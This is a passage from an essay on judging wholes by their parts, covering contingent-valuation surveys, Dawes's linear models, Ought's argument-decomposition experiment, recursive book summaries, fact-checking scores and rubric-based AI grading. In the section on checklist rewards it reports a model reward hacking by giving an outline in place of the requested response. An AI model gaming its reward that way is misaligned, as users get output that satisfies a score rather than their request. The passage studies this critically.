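*Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (Rozin and Stellar, 2009) argues that events after a person's death shift ratings of the life much as its ending does. This can make sense for ratings of quality. If a scientist's theory turns out to be right a year after her death, perhaps her life achieved more than anyone knew. But the news can't have made her any happier while she was alive. If people rate her life as happier because of it, they have let their opinion of the whole distort their judgment of the parts.

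Something similar happens over shorter periods. Wirtz, Chiu and Diener describe research in which European Americans and Asian Americans gave equally good daily reports on average, but European Americans rated the week as a whole more highly. The two groups could simply value different things in a week, but European Americans also recalled spending more of the week in positive moods than Asian Americans did, although the actual proportions didn't differ. At least one group must therefore have misremembered, and the daily reports are better evidence of how much of the week people spent in positive moods.

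### What people would pay for part of a programme

Studies of public goods point to problems with judgments of parts. Economists sometimes value a clean lake or a rescue service by asking people what they would pay for it, a method called contingent valuation. In *Valuing public goods*, Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) asked some people what they would pay to improve disaster preparedness and others what they would pay to improve rescue equipment and personnel, one part of the preparedness programme. The two groups offered roughly the same amount, but people who valued the whole programme first offered much less for the part. Researchers call this *embedding*, and Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, distinguishes two embedding effects in the data.

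Kahneman and Knetsch suggested that people pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, which they can get as easily from buying rescue equipment as from funding a larger package that includes it. But Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran eleven experiments that generally didn't support this explanation. The results also didn't support the ideas that people treat a question about how much they would pay as a request for a donation, or that they have a fixed budget for each kind of good. Baron and Greene favour an explanation based on prominence, roughly that people respond to the feature that stands out most and give too little weight to quantity.

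The payments may also express attitudes. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, the average amounts people offered for 16 issues closely tracked their ratings of how important each threat was. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade develop this idea into a general account in which people's emotional response to the object determines their answer. Attitudes don't add up as quantities do. Someone might rate the importance of protecting each of four rivers at 8 out of 10 and of protecting all four at 9 without contradiction, even though the four separate ratings sum to 32.

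In 2015, Desvousges, Mathews and Train tested whether the amounts people would pay for the parts of a programme add up to what they would pay for the whole. They divided a programme to clean up a river system and lake into four parts, then surveyed different groups of people about the whole programme and about each part. Each person said whether they would pay a randomly chosen cost between $10 and $405. By a cautious estimate, people would pay about $200 for the whole programme, but the amounts for the four parts added up to about $610.

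Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "Reply to 'On the adequacy of scope test results'"*, objects that the survey asked about each part as if it were the only one. Suppose a family would pay $100 to clean up either of two nearby lakes, but only $120 for both, because they can swim in only one at a time. If we ask about each lake separately, the answers add up to $200. To get the right total, we must tell the family that the first lake is already clean and that they have paid for it, and then ask about the second. They will offer only $20 more, for a total of $120. Whitehead argues that the survey didn't give people this kind of information, so economic theory predicts that the sum of the parts will exceed the whole.

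If he is right, the mismatch reflects an interaction between the parts and need not be anyone's mistake. But a local judge can't give the $20 answer without knowing about the first lake. Whitehead acknowledges that telling respondents about it would make the survey more demanding. Bishop and Boyle (2021) agree in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies* that the test raises practical problems even though accepted theory supports it.

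Whitehead's other complaint is about the data. The survey used an inexpensive online sample of 980 volunteers, fewer than 200 of whom valued the whole programme. In that group, 61% said they would pay $45 and 69% said they would pay $80, although a higher price should put people off. He calculated the totals again in three other ways:

| Method of estimation | Whole | Four parts | Parts ÷ whole |
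|---|---|---|---|
| Original cautious method | $200 | $610 | 3.0 |
| Mean, allowing negative values | $250 | $418 | 1.7 |
| Mean, positive values only | $434 | $1,114 | 2.6 |
| Median | $201 | $359 | 1.8 |

In the second and fourth rows, the gap between the parts and the whole wasn't statistically significant, so Whitehead concluded that the data pass the test with those methods. But in every row, the parts' values added up to more than the value of the whole. The second row also depends on valuing one part of the cleanup at minus $49, and the fourth adds up medians, which generally doesn't give the median of the total.

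Desvousges and colleagues replied in 2020 with a list of twelve mistakes. In *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024), Whitehead admits to one of them, a faulty test of whether two estimates differ, but says correcting it doesn't change his conclusion. With a different way of measuring uncertainty, the third row's estimate for the whole could be anywhere from $234 to $2,062, a range that includes the $1,114 for the parts. The survey therefore can't rule out that the parts match the whole, but a range that wide is weak evidence that they do.

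Both sides were connected to the litigation over such damage. According to Whitehead, the oil company BP funded Desvousges, Mathews and Train to discredit contingent valuation after the Deepwater Horizon spill, and he consulted for Florida on its damages claim over the same spill. He also mentions laboratory experiments in which even the values of ordinary market goods didn't readily add up, so the problem probably isn't confined to one survey. But *Contingent Valuation Surveys* argues that respondents are unlikely to be generally insensitive to the size of what they are valuing.

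These results give little reason to trust either number. A household that offered about $150 for each part would owe about $15,000 for a hundred similar projects, so the isolated answers can't safely be added up across a country. But the $200 isn't reliable either if people value the whole by how they feel about clean rivers in general. Different people valued the parts and the whole, so nobody had to face the conflict. Researchers could instead ask the same people for all five amounts, show them the mismatch and let them change any answer. If most people lowered their offers for the parts, that would suggest they had overvalued each part by seeing it alone. If most raised their offer for the whole, that would suggest they had neglected its size. People who kept every answer could explain why, and an explanation like the family's would reveal an interaction.

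### Adding up separate ratings

When there is an outcome to check against, sums of separate ratings often predict it better than overall judgments do. The best-known case for this is the psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. His "improper" models add up a few relevant scores without working out the best weights, for example by weighting them equally. In one example, a university department's admissions committee had rated applicants for graduate study, and the faculty later rated the students who came. The committee's overall ratings correlated only 0.19 with the later ratings, while an equally weighted sum of information from the applications correlated 0.48.

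Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing which factors matter and knowing whether more or less of each is better, but bad at combining them. Someone who reads two files on different days may weigh grades heavily in one and hardly notice them in the other. A sum gives each factor the same weight in every file. But people still have to choose the factors, and a sum works best when more of each factor is better regardless of the others. A committee that added up scores for the four valleys would be consistent but would miss the value of variety among them.

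The later faculty ratings were also overall judgments of people, so the example shows that a sum can predict a considered judgment of the whole better than a hasty judgment can. It doesn't show that a sum should replace the considered judgment. We also have no such later rating for the value of a future world.

In a 2006 study of scientific presentations, Hal Arkes and colleagues compared the two methods more directly. Raters who scored separate qualities agreed with each other more than raters who gave a single overall score. Closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, since raters may agree because their scores all leave out the same thing.

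In experiments published in 2010, Arkes and another group of colleagues had people rate colleges both overall and part by part, and also choose between pairs of them. With ten colleges, the sums of the separate ratings matched people's choices better than their overall ratings did, but with sixty the sums had no such advantage. The choices were judgments of whole colleges, so the result for ten colleges suggests that adding up separate ratings can recover a preference that people already have but express carelessly in a single rating.

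Repeating the ratings could show whether a gap between the rating of the whole and the sum of its parts comes from carelessness or from something the sum leaves out. Suppose a judge rates one applicant well above the total of the separate scores. If the judge was careless, the gap will probably disappear when the judge rates the same file again a month later, and other judges won't share it. If the judge noticed that the applicant's unusual combination of skills is valuable, the gap should recur, and other judges may find it too. But repetition only detects random errors. Most people in the cold-water experiment made the same choice, and Kahneman and colleagues have a good case that it was wrong.

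### Whether the verdict survives

The best available test for errors that people share is whether they keep a judgment after they understand how it conflicts with their other judgments. But an impression can outlast the belief it once supported. In one optical illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Similarly, the life with five extra years may still seem worse to people who no longer believe it is. Researchers should therefore ask people what they would choose for themselves or for someone they love, as well as how the options seem.

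If people give up their verdict on the whole, that isn't conclusive either. They may defer to the sum because arithmetic looks authoritative, especially if the experimenter presents the mismatch as an error. To check for this, researchers could give every participant the arguments for adding up the parts and for judging the whole, but reverse the order for half of them. If the two groups agreed, their verdict would deserve some trust. If the verdict depended on the order, neither method would yet give a stable answer.

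People who keep a judgment of the whole should also be able to name the feature that the parts leave out, and their judgment should change when that feature does. For example, someone who chooses the longer cold-water trial because it leaves a better memory should no longer prefer it if a drug would erase the memory of both trials. Someone who values having both ways of life in the valleys should care less about the last B valley after learning that many others exist elsewhere.

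All of these tests require people to judge the whole as well as the parts. People can do this for a week, a town or a description of a life, but not for an entire future. Researchers can therefore learn which corrections people accept in small cases, but they have to assume that the same corrections apply to worlds too large for anyone to judge as a whole.

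## How evaluation by parts has performed in experiments

In its January 2020 experiment, Ought compared the two ways of judging using Roger Ebert's film reviews, which are short enough for one person to read in full and long enough to divide among several. For each review, an expert read the whole text and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether it was true or not, from smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

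Each judge saw a single step. Some read one small claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others read all the small claims, assumed they were true, and estimated whether the main claim followed. The main claim passed only if every step passed, so one weak step was enough to sink it. Ought also tried showing judges the main claim alone, or with a few quotations:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
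|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The main claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Single steps of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Judges who each saw a fragment of an argument rejected most false arguments, but they also rejected more than half of the true claims, partly because each extra step gave a judge another chance to reject a sound argument.

The figures also make the method look better than it is. Ought chose the passing marks for each row after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. With a more ordinary mark, nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. The longer arguments did barely better than a claim with a few quotations, although some judges of the longer arguments saw slightly more text. Ought's own staff wrote the claims, with instructions to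 choose ones that suited longer arguments.

Judges also tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false, which helps explain why Ought got its best results by following the most sceptical judges.

One false claim that judges accepted was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The supporting claims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Judges didn't notice that these claims don't show the reviewer was excited about the politics. The opposing expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and no quotation could express a flaw in someone else's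 argument.

True claims often failed because the evidence for them was spread too thinly to quote. One film review describes a woman's unpleasant encounters with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who gives away a twist in the book she is reading. No single sentence is much evidence of the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Ought expected larger arguments to help with such cases. They might, but someone would still have to read the whole paragraph to notice its tone.

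Ought hoped to move on to deeper arguments and eventually to whole collections of books. Commenting later on Evans's announcement of the results, Wei Dai wrote that the experiments did not seem "very conclusive" and that he could find no further updates. His assessment of the experiments is fair, since they used only 49 arguments and the passing marks were fitted to those same arguments.

### Summaries of summaries

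A year and a half later, OpenAI built a much taller tree, in which a language model did most of the tasks. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise novels too long for it to read at once. The model could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. So a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the book. At each step it also saw summaries of earlier parts of the book.

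Dividing the work saved a lot of human time. A person needed over twelve hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, which together took more than fifty times as long as one of the small tasks. To train the model, people compared summaries of the same short text, judging only how well each one matched that text. Higher in the tree, the text was a set of summaries.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. They also got much lower ratings than the model's work on any of the separate steps.

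The gap reflects errors that accumulated on the way up the tree, as they can in amplification. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that they want a dance. The model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A person checking the next level's summary against this one would have had no reason to object.

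Readers complained that many summaries missed the essence of a story and listed unimportant details instead. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues also describe a problem that summarising each chapter better would not fix. A book may build up love or resentment between two people through many small hints. If each hint is too slight to include in a chapter summary, the final summary will omit the book's main theme. The police who paint doors blue in the valleys could escape notice in the same way.

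Some of the failures came from the limits of 2021 models. Wu and colleagues wanted people and the model to go back to the original text when a summary was confusing, but their models couldn't hold enough text. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) notes that newer models can compare entire long texts at once, so developers no longer have to cut up a novel just to fit it into a model. A description of a world with billions of people would still have to be cut up or drastically shortened.

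### True statements in a false order

People still divide long texts for another reason, which is to find out exactly where the errors are. A common method splits a text into single statements and checks each against a source. *FactAlign* (2024) gives the general form. Let f(a) be 1 if the source supports statement a, and 0 if it doesn't. The score of a text with statements a₁ to aₙ is then

A(f(a₁), f(a₂), …, f(aₙ)),

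where A is an aggregation rule such as the average.

Zheng and colleagues built a test to expose a weakness in this method. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and later she goes out with John. Moving the outing to the beginning leaves each statement true but suggests that the outing provoked the violence. Every statement scores 1 in both versions, so no choice of A can distinguish them. The four valleys had the same problem, except that the scores missed variety rather than order.

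The test uses 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote them up in the new order as a continuous story. In the easiest version, the program reversed 80% to 90% of the pairs of events, and in the hardest only 5% to 15%. Two people checked 200 of the false stories and found that nearly all of them read smoothly and differed in meaning from the originals. The scores below give the chance that a method rates a true account above a false one, so guessing would score 50%:

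| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| FactScore, which checks single facts | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, which checks single sentences | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole of both texts | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, which checks single facts and the order of events | 65.3% |

FactScore and the whole-text judge both used GPT-4o mini, so the difference of almost 14 points between them comes from how they used the model. The whole-text judge didn't do well either. But GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, so whole-text judges will probably improve. A better model wouldn't help FactScore, because even a perfect checker would find every statement true.

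DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues designed, measures order separately. It multiplies the share of events that are true by a score for their order, which falls from 1 to 0 as more pairs of events come the wrong way round. It then averages the result with the share of true descriptions, giving each kind of statement a weight in proportion to its number. Suppose a story contains eight events and two descriptions, all true, but half the pairs of events are reversed. Its score is

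0.8 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6,

and the same story in the right order scores 1.

Zheng and colleagues knew that order mattered, so they only had to add a record of it, much like the clerk's slip of paper. But the score has no term for other ways of misleading people with true statements, such as leaving out that John is Amy's brother. Even on order, the improvement was modest, and in the hardest version DoveScore did slightly worse than the best whole-text judge.

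### Marking by rubric

When work has no single right answer to compare it with, evaluators often use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used unusually detailed rubrics to grade AI agents on reproducing the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. For each paper, one of its authors helped divide the task into its main contributions, then into smaller results, and finally into requirements that an expert could check in less than fifteen minutes. The resulting trees contain 8,316 requirements in total. Each requirement is scored 1 or 0, and each branch gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

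Suppose a paper has a main experiment weighted 3 and a minor one weighted 1. An agent that meets half the requirements for the main experiment and all of those for the minor one scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%.

Starace and colleagues designed the trees so that an agent that meets every requirement under a branch has achieved what the branch describes. This justifies a score of 100% but not partial scores. A weighted average gives an agent the same credit for meeting a requirement whether or not it has met the others, although a correct program for analysing data isn't much use if the program for collecting the data doesn't work. The trees list earlier steps before later ones but don't record exactly which steps depend on which. Starace and colleagues suggest adding these dependencies. They also accept that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid.

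Scores for one type of requirement can be poor predictors of scores for the others. In a cheaper version of the test, graders check only whether the agent wrote the right code, without running it. OpenAI's o1 scored 43% on this version and 24% on the full test, and the correlation between its two scores was only 0.48.

A language model does the marking. Unlike Ought's judges, it is given the whole paper for each requirement, along with as many of the relevant files as fit in its context window, so the test divides the verdict into parts but not most of the reading. In a comparison with human graders on five papers, the model that Starace and colleagues chose marked 83% of the requirements correctly.

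Errors at that rate don't fully cancel out. Suppose the judge gets 17% of the satisfied requirements wrong, and 17% of the unsatisfied ones. An agent that meets 20% of equally weighted requirements will score about 30%, and one that meets 80% will score about 70%. The better agent still scores higher, so the scores are more reliable for ranking agents than for measuring how good their work is. But even the ranking could be wrong if the judge made more mistakes on one agent's work than on another's. Starace and colleagues expect that more reliable judges will need less finely divided rubrics, which suggests that much of the division compensates for the unreliability of current judges.

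In medicine, a good average can conceal dangerous failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, describes HealthBench, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics. Leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but performance dropped by a third in the worst cases, and the models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for information they needed. If a system gave perfect advice in 95 of 100 conversations and told five people having heart attacks to go to bed, it would still average 95%. Similarly, one secret prison among a million happy districts would lower a world's average even less.

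### Learning from the score

The faults of a rubric matter more when an AI learns from it. Developers can easily reward the right answer to a sum, but not a good essay. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics can provide a reward for work that is hard to check. They are also useful when the answer is known, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The survey mentions one study in which training on both rubrics and checkable answers worked better than training on either alone.

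*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives the instructions for having a language model write such rubrics. The model sorts criteria into four categories (Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall) and assigns each criterion a weight. Leaving out something essential is supposed to make the whole response invalid, but a plain weighted sum may not have that effect. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion worth 5, two important ones worth 3 each, and three optional ones worth 1 each. A response that meets everything except the essential criterion scores 9 out of 14, while one that meets the essential criterion and one important one scores 8. A response that misses the essential criterion is sure to score lower than one that meets it only if that criterion weighs more than all the others combined.

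A response can also meet every requirement on a checklist without being what the user asked for. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes training a language model on checklists of easily verified requirements, each covering one aspect of quality. The reward models in the title are models trained to score responses. In early experiments with checklists, the language model sometimes produced a high-level overview instead of the requested response. The researchers suspected reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. An outline, for example, could mention every character and event on a checklist without being the story the user wanted.

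Other researchers had met a similar problem in 2023 and handled it by adding three instructions they chose themselves to every evaluation. This can fix a fault that somebody has noticed. To find unnoticed faults, developers could pause training at intervals and ask people to compare complete responses from earlier and later versions of the model, without showing them the checklist. If checklist scores kept rising but people no longer preferred the later responses, the model would be learning to satisfy the checklist instead of the user.

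### Comparing finished work

*GDPval* (2025) tests AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations by comparing complete pieces of work. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional, and ranks them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested in 2025. On a selected set of tasks, the experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better.

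An expert who sees the finished work can notice how its parts fit together even if nobody has listed this as a criterion. One task asks for a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour. An accountant might see that the profit is implausible for a tour of that size, even though each section looks correct on its own. But the accountant might also miss a small arithmetic error that a checklist would have caught, or be swayed by an attractive layout. Claude did particularly well on appearance, including document formatting.

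The experts may also have guessed which work came from an AI. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. An expert prejudiced for or against AI could have ranked the work accordingly. Prejudice is much less likely to affect a judgment on a criterion like "the total for September is correct".

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, combined the two methods by giving a language model a rubric and having it compare complete pieces of work. When three different models were used as judges, any two of them gave the same verdict on 72% to 77% of the comparisons. So judges can disagree on about a quarter of comparisons even when they see the complete work and have the same criteria.

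A fair test of the methods would have one group of experts compare complete pieces of work while another group scored the same pieces by rubric. To tell which group was right when they disagreed, the researchers would need an independent measure of quality, such as how many corrections a client had to make before using the work.

### When nobody can check the whole

Researchers could discover the failures in these experiments because somebody knew the right answer. An expert had read the review that Ought's judges misunderstood, and two people had read the book whose summary failed to convey the plot. Nobody can examine a whole future world, so if evaluating one by parts went wrong, there might be no comparable way to find out.

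The best substitute is to measure how accuracy changes as the whole gets larger, while people can still check it. Ought could have continued from single reviews to books and then to collections of books. If judging by parts stayed accurate at every size, that would be some reason to trust it on wholes too large for anyone to check. The book summaries are weak evidence against trusting it. Quality fell from the single steps to the complete book, but the model was an early one and made many mistakes unrelated to dividing the text.

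Most answers in these experiments also concern facts or how well someone did a task. For example, whether a reviewer admired a film's politics doesn't depend on the values of the person judging. The weights in a rubric are closer to value judgments, because they express how much one achievement matters compared with another. But the test of PaperBench's marker checks only whether the marker passes and fails the right requirements, so it doesn't test the weights. To do that, researchers could ask each paper's author to rank several attempts as wholes and compare that ranking with the rubric's.

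A similar experiment could use descriptions of small towns, each short enough for one person to read in full. Some people would rank whole towns, while others would each judge a few households or streets and pass on notes. The researchers could write pairs of towns that differ only in something that can't be seen from any single household, such as whether friendships are mutual or whether the last speakers of a language are about to move away. If the people who read everything cared about the difference and the combined notes didn't show it, the method would have missed something those readers value.
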